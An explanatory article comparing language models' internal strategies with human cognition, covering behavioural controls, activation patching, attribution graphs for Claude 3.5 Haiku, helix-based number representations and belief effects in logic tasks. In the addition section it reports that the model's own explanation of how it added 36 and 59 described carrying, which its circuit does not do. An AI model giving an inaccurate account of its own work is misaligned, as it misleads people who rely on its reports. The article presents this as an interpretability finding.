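# How far language models' internal strategies resemble human cognition and theory of mind

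## What it means for a model to reason like a person, and how this is tested

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Most models in public use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained further to act as assistants. Language models often give the answers a person would give, and two groups of researchers study whether they arrive at those answers in a similar way. Cognitive scientists give models the experiments they designed for people. Interpretability researchers trace how the network computes an answer internally.

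A model's answer alone doesn't show whether it reasoned like a person, because different methods can give the same answer. Asked for 47 + 38, a schoolchild and a language model both answer 85. The child may have added 7 and 8, written down the 5, carried the 1 and then added up the tens. Another child may have added 40 to 47 and taken away 2, and an adult may remember the result. The model could have used any of these methods, or one that no person uses.

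Mistakes help narrow down which method was used to solve a problem. When adding 47 and 38, someone who forgets the carried 1 gets 75, while someone who rounds 38 up to 40 and forgets to subtract the 2 gets 87. If a model's wrong answers were usually ten too low, there would be some reason to suspect that it carries, but confirming this would require examining its internal computations.

### The same problem, the same steps, the same machinery

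The usual way to distinguish these possibilities comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. Marr (1982) explains it with a supermarket cash register, which he describes at three levels.

The computational level describes what a cash register does and why. The register adds prices because addition is the only operation that meets shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers and the procedure it follows, typically decimal digits and carrying. The implementation level describes the wires and transistors that perform the procedure.

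A model can resemble a person by solving the same problem, taking the same steps, or using the same machinery. Nobody disputes that computer chips differ from brain tissue, so most of the argument is about whether the steps are the same.

A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gives the example of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. A digital computer does this with a serial algorithm, while an apparatus of lasers and photographic plates does it in parallel. Conversely, a child who adds from right to left may follow the same algorithm as a cash register on different hardware, and two children with the same kind of brain can use different methods for 47 + 38.

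Two systems can produce similar outputs from different internal computations, which philosophers call multiple realisability. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model that closely fits human behaviour can therefore look like a better explanation of human thought than it is. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) extends the warning to models whose activity correlates with brain recordings.

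Behaviour can still give evidence about the steps if the experimenter picks the right cases. Marr points out that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when someone pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, mainly because of experiments on human perception, but they kept their account of the problem the brain was solving.

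### Controls borrowed from work with infants and animals

Psychologists who study babies and animals cannot assume that a subject does a task the way an adult would, so they habitually look for another strategy that would produce the same behaviour and design a control that rules it out. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI research has neglected experiments of this kind. She makes the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. In 2026 she published six principles for such testing in *AI Magazine*.

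Her first example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping.

The second example took much longer to sort out. In 2007 researchers showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. In one episode a shape pushed it up, and in another a different shape pushed it down. Almost all the infants reached for the helper afterwards, which suggested an early preference for helpful behaviour. In 2012 a second group noticed that the circle bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping episodes. When they moved the bounce to the other episodes,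 infants tended to choose the shape that pushed the circle down, and when both episodes had a bounce the choices split evenly. The original study's lead author disputed in 2015 that the bounce explained the first result. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

An equivalent test for language models is to change a problem in a way that should make no difference to someone who understands it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A solver that takes "but 5 of them" as a cue to subtract will answer 185. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when such details were added. Those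 models are now old, and their scores don't show how current models would do, but the same test can be used on any model.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran a similar test with letter puzzles, such as what pqrs should change to if abc changes to abd. They then posed puzzles using an invented alphabet, with some letters out of order or symbols in place of letters. People solved these versions about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models in the study did much worse.

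A right answer can also come from the wrong rule. Mitchell's group gave people and three reasoning models puzzles in which they had to work out how coloured grids change, produce the next grid and state the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' unintended rules relied on the digits that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzles.

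Part of that gap comes from the format, because people saw colours and had no digits to mislead them. It is also unclear whether the models used their stated rules to produce the grids. Mitchell found that each model's rule almost always described the grid the model generated, even when both were wrong. This suggests that the rule produced the grid, but a model could also have reached the grid some other way and then fitted a description to it. Mitchell treats stated rules as a first approximation to the mechanism.

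Controls also matter because a subject can have an ability and still fail the test for an unrelated reason. Psychologists call this the difference between competence and performance. Infants may fail to search for a hidden toy because they cannot yet coordinate the movements. When Mitchell's group showed the grids as images, the models did badly overall, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then got the size of the grid wrong.

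### Comparing a model's answers with human data

Even with the controls in place, the experimenter must decide which measurement of the model corresponds to which measurement of a person, a decision that Shah and colleagues call a linking hypothesis. For example, people take longer over harder problems, but a model has no exact equivalent of reaction time. One substitute is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a word. Another is the length of the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before answering. A strong fit under one measure can weaken or vanish under another, so any claim of resemblance depends on the measure used.

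Shah and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer, or justify an answer that the model had already reached.

Researchers can also fit a cognitive model, a small mathematical model of how someone makes a judgment. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes one of predictions about how long things last, such as the total length of a film that has been running for an hour. A Bayesian answer combines that observation with a prior, here a belief about how long films usually run. Given enough answers, a researcher can infer the prior that best explains them. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues did this with GPT-4, and the priors they recovered can be compared with people's.

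A Bayesian model that fits a system's choices summarises them compactly and predicts new ones. Ku and colleagues note that such a model can be useful even if the system only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the system carries out the Bayesian calculation.

### How a transformer processes text

Testing the steps more directly requires some knowledge of how language models work. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen.

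Each token keeps its own running list of numbers, known as the residual stream. Every layer reads from the list and adds something to it. If *x* is the list for one token, a typical layer does this in two stages:

*x* → *x* + (output of the attention heads) → *x* + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the feed-forward network)

McCormick (2025) compares the arrangement to an assembly line, where each station makes a small adjustment to the passing part. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Mia lost her key", a head might bring information about "Mia" to the position of "her". The feed-forward network works on each token separately. All the numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

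At the end, the model uses the list at the last token to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. It converts the logits *z* into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

A person can spend longer on a hard sum before speaking, but a transformer's pass through its layers has a fixed length. The transformer has to fit its computation into that pass or write out intermediate tokens and read them back.

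### What probes, patching and steering can show

Interpretability researchers search a model's activations for features, which are directions or patterns that represent something a person can name, such as a colour or a place. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a piece of information from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Ku and colleagues point out that all such readings are correlations, and that showing a representation causes behaviour requires an intervention.

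Activation patching is the main intervention. The researcher runs the model on two texts, replaces some activations in one run with those from the other, and checks whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. Here is a small example with invented numbers. The two texts are:

- A: "Mia put the key in the drawer. The key is in the"
- B: "Mia put the key in the box. The key is in the"

The measure is the logit for "box" minus the logit for "drawer". Suppose it is −5 in run A, where the model favours "drawer", and +5 in run B. The hypothesis is that the model first holds the location at the word that names it, and that attention heads later copy it to the end of the text. To test this, the researcher moves activations from B into run A, one position and one layer at a time, and gets these results:

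| Position of the patch in run A | After layer 5 | After layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "drawer" | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| The final "the" | −5 | +4.5 |

After layer 5, a swap at "drawer" changes the answer to "box", and a swap at the end of the text does nothing. After layer 20, only the swap at the end changes the answer. The information about the location has therefore moved from "drawer" to the end of the text somewhere between those layers, as the hypothesis predicted. Because the texts differ only in the word for the location, the change in the answer must come from the location and not from Mia or the key. This result covers only one pair of texts, so a researcher would repeat the test over many pairs. It also doesn't show whether the model has another way of reaching the same answer.

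In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's activations and observes how its behaviour changes. Ku and colleagues mention features that researchers can manipulate to produce honesty or role-playing. Steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but on its own it is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because a large enough change to the activations may put the network into a state it never enters by itself.

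Researchers differ over which of Marr's levels these tools reach. Ku and colleagues place patching at the implementation level, alongside methods that switch neurons on and off in animals. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that interpretability can study a model's representations and algorithms as well. The example with the key supports the second view, because it intervenes on what is, loosely speaking, the hardware to test a hypothesis about the order of steps. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that behavioural studies should guide this work, because odd errors and patterns of breakdown suggest which mechanisms to look for.

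### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne story

All of these methods also apply to theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their actions from these. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief task, in which someone must say what a character wrongly believes. In the best-known version, from the 1980s, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person being tested is then asked where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back.

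Sally will look in the basket because she did not see anyone move the marble. The test works because her belief is false. If nobody had moved the marble, a child could answer correctly by saying where it was, without thinking about Sally.

A correct answer can still come from several procedures. A model might track what Sally saw, apply the cruder rule that people look where they left things, or repeat an answer from the many copies of this story in its training text. If Sally watches through a window as Anne moves the marble, the correct answer becomes the box, and both shortcuts give the wrong answer. The procedure matters because models often answer the standard stories correctly but can fail when the stories are changed slightly.

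### Three answers

Researchers commonly give three answers to whether models reason through the same steps as people. One is that they largely do, at least for language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics, defends the expectation that models and people converge on similar mechanisms. The linguist Philip Resnik doubts that they do.

Others, including Mitchell, hold that models reach the same results as people through different steps. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" with non-human cognitive mechanisms.

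The third answer is that the resemblance varies by task, as examples collected by Ku and colleagues suggest. Like people, models that process both images and text easily spot a single distinctive object, but they get worse as clutter grows when the target is a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares. Counting is different. People who can count 30 letters can also count 29, but when GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, probably because 30 is more common in written text.

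Both findings come from behaviour alone, so they only partly show which steps were used. A more direct test would alter the model's activations while it adds 47 and 38. If the model carries the 1, some of those activations should represent the fact that 7 and 8 add up to more than 9. Replacing them with the corresponding activations from 47 + 31, where there is nothing to carry, should then change the answer from 85 to 75.

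## Naming a capital, planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran experiments of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model names a state capital, finishes a rhyming couplet and adds 36 and 59. The model does all three without writing out its reasoning, so any intermediate steps must happen inside the network.

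A person might take the same steps to name the capital or plan the rhyme. The model's method for adding is stranger, and psychologists have more evidence about how people add than about how they do the other two tasks.

### How attribution graphs work

The patching example with Mia's key started from a guess about where the model holds the location. An attribution graph, a diagram for one text and one next token, is a way to find such guesses. Its points are features, and its arrows show how much each feature strengthens or weakens a later one.

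Lindsey and colleagues use features rather than single neurons as the points in their diagram, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To get these features, they trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and many stand for something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers run a text through the substitute, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, and delete the weak connections. They then group similar features by hand, so that several features about Texas become one box in the diagram.

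The substitute model doesn't match the original exactly, so the graph includes extra points for the mismatch, and nobody can interpret those points. The substitute also copies the original's attention patterns, so the graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

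The researchers estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that even in those cases its graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The published cases are successes, so they show that the model uses a strategy at least sometimes, not that it usually does.

### From Dallas to Austin

The first text is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person who didn't have the answer ready would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model could answer without identifying Texas if it had memorised a similar sentence.

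In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features for saying "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened, but the features that promote naming a capital barely changed. The model then named other state capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

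The best evidence for the middle step comes from replacing the model's Texas features with California ones. The researchers found the California features by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the text, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced this answer. The swap also worked with some places that are not US states, but the researchers had to activate those features more strongly.

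The graph also contains the memorised link, as direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features that bypass Texas. Both routes contribute to the same answer at once, and Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every text they studied.

### Planning a rhyme

The second text is a request for a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

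When a language model had to rhyme with "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to improvise by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

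The planned word also affected the words before it. At "like", the rabbit features activated features for comparisons, which lead naturally to "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model wrote a line that led to "habit". Steering towards a different word changed the ending only when it was done at the line break.

To test how general this was, the researchers took 25 random poems and activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night". One attempt with "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the features seem to represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

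The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may improvise the rhymes in the others, or the substitute network may lack the features that would show a plan.

When people write verse, they too sometimes choose the rhyme first and write towards it. But Lindsey and colleagues tested no people on either task, so the resemblance rests on common experience of how one might find a capital or a rhyme. Their experiments establish how the model does these tasks, but not whether people also use a memorised and a reasoned route side by side, or how often people choose the last word of a line before starting it.

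### How people add two-digit numbers

For addition, there is good evidence about both people and language models. Adults recall single-digit sums from memory and use a procedure for longer ones, as Goettfried and Zamarian (2025) explain in *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a review of eye-tracking studies.

The procedure varies a good deal. Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, gave 48 students pairs of two-digit numbers to add without paper, and asked after each one how they had solved it. They sorted the answers into 13 categories, including these:

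| Strategy | Working for 72 + 46 |
|---|---|
| Adding by columns | (2 + 6) + (70 + 40) |
| Rounding the second number up | (72 + 50) − 4 |
| Rounding the first number up | (80 + 46) − 8 |
| Moving units across | 78 + 40 |

Adding by columns was the most common strategy, used on 56% of all problems, but the students changed strategy when the units added up to more than 9 and they had to carry. Students with little anxiety about mathematics added by columns on 74% of the problems without a carry and 50% of those with one. Among the anxious students, the share fell from 74% to 27%, and many pictured the sum written out on paper instead. Across both groups, students rounded the second number up on 1% of the problems without a carry and 12% of those with one.

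These figures rely on the students' own accounts of what they did, which can be wrong. Response times avoid this problem, and they also show that carrying takes effort. The less anxious students averaged 5.1 seconds without a carry and 6.9 with one. *No developmental fronto-parietal shift in brain activation during mental arithmetic* (2026) reports that carrying makes people of all ages slower and less accurate, which researchers attribute to the load on working memory. Larger unit digits also make a sum harder. *Categorical and continuous* reports that people find 24 + 37 easier than 17 + 39, although both sums need a carry and have similar totals.

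In one study that Goettfried and Zamarian review, people looked longer at the unit digits of addition problems that required a carry. The detailed pattern of their eye movements indicated that they began by adding the units exactly to find out whether to carry, rather than by estimating.

People also take advantage of round numbers. In *Decade effects in mental addition*, Neth and Payne (2025) had adults add lists of numbers in their heads. Lists were easier when they contained pairs with a round sum, such as 6 and 4, and people who could choose the order arranged their additions to use such pairs.

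### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The model's method for 36 + 59 has two main parts, which run in parallel:

- **Rough size:** a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. So the rough estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer.

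The last digit comes from a feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues describe features like this as entries in a memorised addition table, and note that many people have memorised the same table.

The rest of the model's method for 36 + 59 is less familiar. Someone adding by columns gets 15 from the units and carries the 1 to the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to that carried 1. The model still gets the tens digit right because its rough estimate takes in both whole numbers, including their units. Treating 59 as "near 60" is a little like rounding up, but a person who rounds gets 36 + 60 = 96 and then has to subtract 1. The model doesn't need this correction because the rough estimate and the last digit, 5, together give 95.

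Anthropic's researchers tested whether the two parts are separate. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. If the model were using column addition, where the tens depend on the units, the estimate should have weakened too. The model's answer became 98, which has the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91.

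If the model adds 47 and 38 in the same way, it doesn't carry a 1. Suppose a researcher replaced the activations for the last digit of the sum with those from 47 + 31, which ends in 8. The rough estimate would still be near 85, so the model should answer 88. A model that added by columns would lose the carried 1 as well and answer 78.

A wrong answer may not show whether a model adds the way a person does. Someone who adds 36 and 59 and forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model with the right last digit and a rough estimate of 89 would also get 85, the nearest number ending in 5. The model's own explanation doesn't help either. When the researchers asked how it got 95, its reply described carrying the 1, which the circuit doesn't do.

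The model also uses the table entry for 6 and 9 outside sums written with a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a list of references, where the model predicts the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This reuse resembles how people apply the same arithmetic to prices, dates and ages.

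Like the model, people may estimate the size of a sum alongside the exact calculation. In another study from Goettfried and Zamarian's review, people solved spoken problems while looking at pictures of landscapes. Their gaze moved further to the right for additions than for subtractions as soon as they heard which operation to perform, before they could have worked out the answer. The reviewers suggest that this early shift may help narrow the range of possible answers. This evidence is indirect, and it does not show whether people combine an estimate with a last digit as the model does.

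### Numbers as positions on circles

The graph describes what Claude 3.5 Haiku computes, but it doesn't show how a model represents numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, represent numbers using a line combined with several circles. Each number is a little further along the line than the one before.

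On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* sits at the point

(cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*))

so counting up by *T* leads once round and back to the start. The models use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The position on the circle of ten gives a number's last digit, and the position on the circle of two shows whether it is odd or even. A point that moves round a circle while also climbing in a straight line traces a helix, and this is the name that Kantamneni and Tegmark give to the whole code. It describes each number with nine values, one for the line and two for each circle.

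Circles make addition simple, because adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle of ten, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. For 47 + 38, the 7 is at 252 degrees and the 8 at 288. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. On all four circles the sum looks like this:

| Circle | Position of 47 | Position of 38 | Position of the sum |
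|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 47 | 38 | 85 |

The number that matches all four positions is 85. Going past 10 on the third circle doesn't affect the fourth, so this method doesn't involve carrying either.

Neighbouring numbers on the circle of 100 are less than 4 degrees apart, and the model's positions are not exact, so this circle alone may not separate them reliably. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that the small circles make up for this. For example, on the circle of two, 17 is directly opposite both 16 and 18.

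To test whether the models use this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum and replaced the activations at the first number with their helix for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer for the new number by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they copied in that number's full activations. An ordinary polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.1. Those nine values therefore contain most of the information about a number that GPT-J uses in addition. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so numbers probably have further structure that it leaves out.

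Kantamneni and Tegmark could also follow the order of events. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last token. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into logits. They could not find out how the middle layers combine the two helices. They suspect that the network uses the rule

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

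but they were unable to isolate this calculation. They also warn against assuming that every model adds in this way. The helix for the sum accounted for less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models', and a model that reads each digit as a separate token must need extra steps.

These results fit the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku reasonably well. A circle of ten would supply the last digit, and the line and the large circle would supply the rough size. But the models are different, and Anthropic's researchers found some features, such as one for numbers beginning with 9, that circles don't describe.

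### Six months after August

Models also represent the months of the year in a circle, in calendar order. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B nevertheless uses addition to work out which month comes six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than going halfway round the circle.

Researchers patched activations in both directions between sums and questions about months. When they moved activations for the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama answered "February". Across many such sums, the patched model gave the right month about as often as Llama normally does. When they moved activations from a question about August into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Patches from months into sums produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100,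 more than 60% of the time, and never led the model to name a month.

The patching results also rule out the circle of months as the place where the addition happens. Some questions have the answer March because the sum is 3 and others because it is 15, but these are the same point on a circle of twelve. After patching, the first kind gave 3 and the second gave 15, so the model still distinguished them.

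Llama uses the same small group of neurons for much of its addition, whether it is adding months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 of these neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Setting them to zero cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and setting the rest of the layer to zero only cut it to 86%. Each neuron works on one of the circles. Two of them handle whether a number is odd or even, and without those two the model gave more probability to the numbers just above and below the correct answer.

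Llama struggles most with converting the sum back to a month. It correctly answered 82% of questions about months up to 12 ahead, and most of its errors came when the answer fell in the following year. For harder questions, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching showed that the model had often computed the correct sum (30 in this case) even when it named the wrong month.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) later extended the test to 95 months ahead. Llama correctly answered all 66 questions with a sum of 12 or less, which need no conversion, but only about a third of the rest. Its accuracy over all 1,074 questions was 36.3%.

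Todd and colleagues then trained the model only to bring its internal positions for the month and the number of months closer to perfect circles, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as after ordinary training on the right answers. This is good evidence that the circles matter. However, copying the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%, so the training must have changed something else that the circles don't capture. The steering experiments by Feucht and colleagues show a similar gap. They could change the month by moving the model's position on the circles, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size.

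Goodfire, where Feucht and colleagues did some of this work, suspects that no reader would solve the August problem the way Llama does. This is probably right for English speakers, who tend to recite the months in order, but Chinese speakers are different. Their name for August, 8月, means "eight month" (*Does Number Perception Cause Automatic Shifts of Spatial Attention?*). *The linguistic transparency of first language calendar terms affects calendar calculations* (Bassetti, Clarke and Trenkic, 2018) contrasts the English speakers' verbal list with the numbers that Chinese speakers use, and describes the numbers as more efficient.

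To find the seventh month after November, a Chinese speaker can add 11 and 7 to get 18, then subtract 12 to reach June. Llama goes through the same stages, although nobody has yet worked out how it does the last one. Chinese speakers are also slower when the calculation crosses the end of the year, which is where Llama makes most of its mistakes.

People use more than one method to reason about months, even within one language. In *Analog and semantic models of judgments about the months of the year*, Friedman (1984) asked undergraduates whether one month was closer to another going forwards or backwards in time. They were slower and less accurate when the two distances were closer to equal. He explained this with a model in which people compare positions, as they might on a dial.

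### Where "alien" fits

Lindsey and colleagues describe AI as an intelligence "reminiscent of our own" in some ways and "entirely alien in others". Goodfire also says that representing a number with several circles probably seems alien, but that the mathematics is common.

These models add two numbers by working out the sum's approximate size and its last digit at the same time, then combining them without carrying. No strategy in Ashkenazi and Najjar's list resembles this. The models also represent numbers on circles with periods of two and five. These circles have no counterpart in written numbers, where the last digit already shows whether a number is even or divisible by five.

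The models' code for numbers resembles decimal notation, which Kantamneni and Tegmark point out is also a set of repeating cycles, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. They think the models use circles because reading a position off a line is too imprecise, which is also why people add with digits instead of a slide rule. Their preliminary results on GPT-J suggest that the model would be much less accurate if it added along the line alone. The models' preference for tens presumably comes from text written by people who count in tens. It persists in the month task, even though the calendar runs in twelves.

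Some of the strangeness also comes from comparing different kinds of evidence. Psychologists identify strategies such as rounding up from people's reports, response times and eye movements, while interpretability researchers look at the activations of individual neurons. A student who says she remembered that 6 + 9 = 15 hasn't explained how her brain stores or finds that fact, and the process might look as odd as Llama's circles. The missing carry is a firmer difference because it concerns the steps of the calculation rather than how the numbers are represented.

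Little research has examined whether models vary their strategy from problem to problem, as people do. The students in Ashkenazi and Najjar's study switched methods depending on the problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that adding on circles may be one of several methods a model uses together, but they did not test whether the mixture changes from sum to sum.

One way to compare how people and models add is to look at their errors. All three models in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study did worse when the numbers were large, but adding large numbers doesn't necessarily involve difficult carries. People find 17 + 39 harder than 24 + 37 because its unit digits are bigger. A model that adds on circles has no obvious reason to share this difficulty, because on a circle of ten digits the step from 9 to 0 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

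## Logic problems: shared errors and rule-like steps

People solving logic problems tend to let their existing beliefs affect whether they accept an argument. Language models make similar errors, so logic problems are a good way to study how strongly similar errors suggest that models and people follow the same reasoning steps.

### How belief affects people's logic

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this pair:

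| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | All students read. | All students read. |
| Second premise | Some people who read also write essays. | Some people who read are professors. |
| Conclusion | Therefore some students write essays. | Therefore some students are professors. |

Both arguments are invalid for the same reason. The readers who write essays might all be non-students, and so might the readers who are professors. People often accept the first argument but are much less likely to accept the second. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. Psychologists call such influences of believability on reasoning content effects.

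In 1968, the psychologist Peter Wason found another difficulty with a card task. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the four cards on the table show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that every card with a D on one side must have a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule?

The correct cards to turn over are D and 7. A D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but no letter on the back of the 3 could. Most people correctly choose D, but many more choose 3 than 7. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians get the task right less than half the time.

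The same problem becomes much easier when it is about drinking. Each card stands for a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that nobody under 21 may drink alcohol. When the four cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly check the beer and the 16. But familiar content doesn't always help. Lampinen and colleagues point to several studies in which people did poorly even with plausible rules.

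Many psychologists explain these effects with two systems of reasoning, a fast, intuitive one and a slower one that works through the logic. People who take longer over logic problems do tend to get more of them right.

### The same errors in language models

Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave logic problems to nearly 1,000 people and five language models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 trained to follow instructions, and GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems because the models might have memorised the published ones.

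In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both did well, and whether the sentences were believable made no significant difference to their accuracy.

On syllogisms, the people and all five models were significantly more accurate when belief and logic favoured the same answer. As in earlier research on people, the main error was accepting an argument because its conclusion was believable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 judged arguments more by believability than by validity, while GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised most valid arguments but also accepted several invalid ones.

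On the card task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Overall, people did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, but only when the rule was realistic. The larger models generally did better than people. All five models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although for two of them the difference was only marginally significant.

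*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, the longer preprint of the study, which first appeared in 2022, reports that on the first two tasks the models tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy and the type of problem. On the card task, people's typical error was to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, like D and 3. The models made this error less often than people did, and more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule. But this difference partly depended on the scoring method, and with a simpler one, some of the models' errors looked more like people's.

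None of these models wrote out any reasoning. The researchers gave each one a fixed set of answers and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, which may help them as extra time helps people. These results therefore do not show how strongly belief affects current models.

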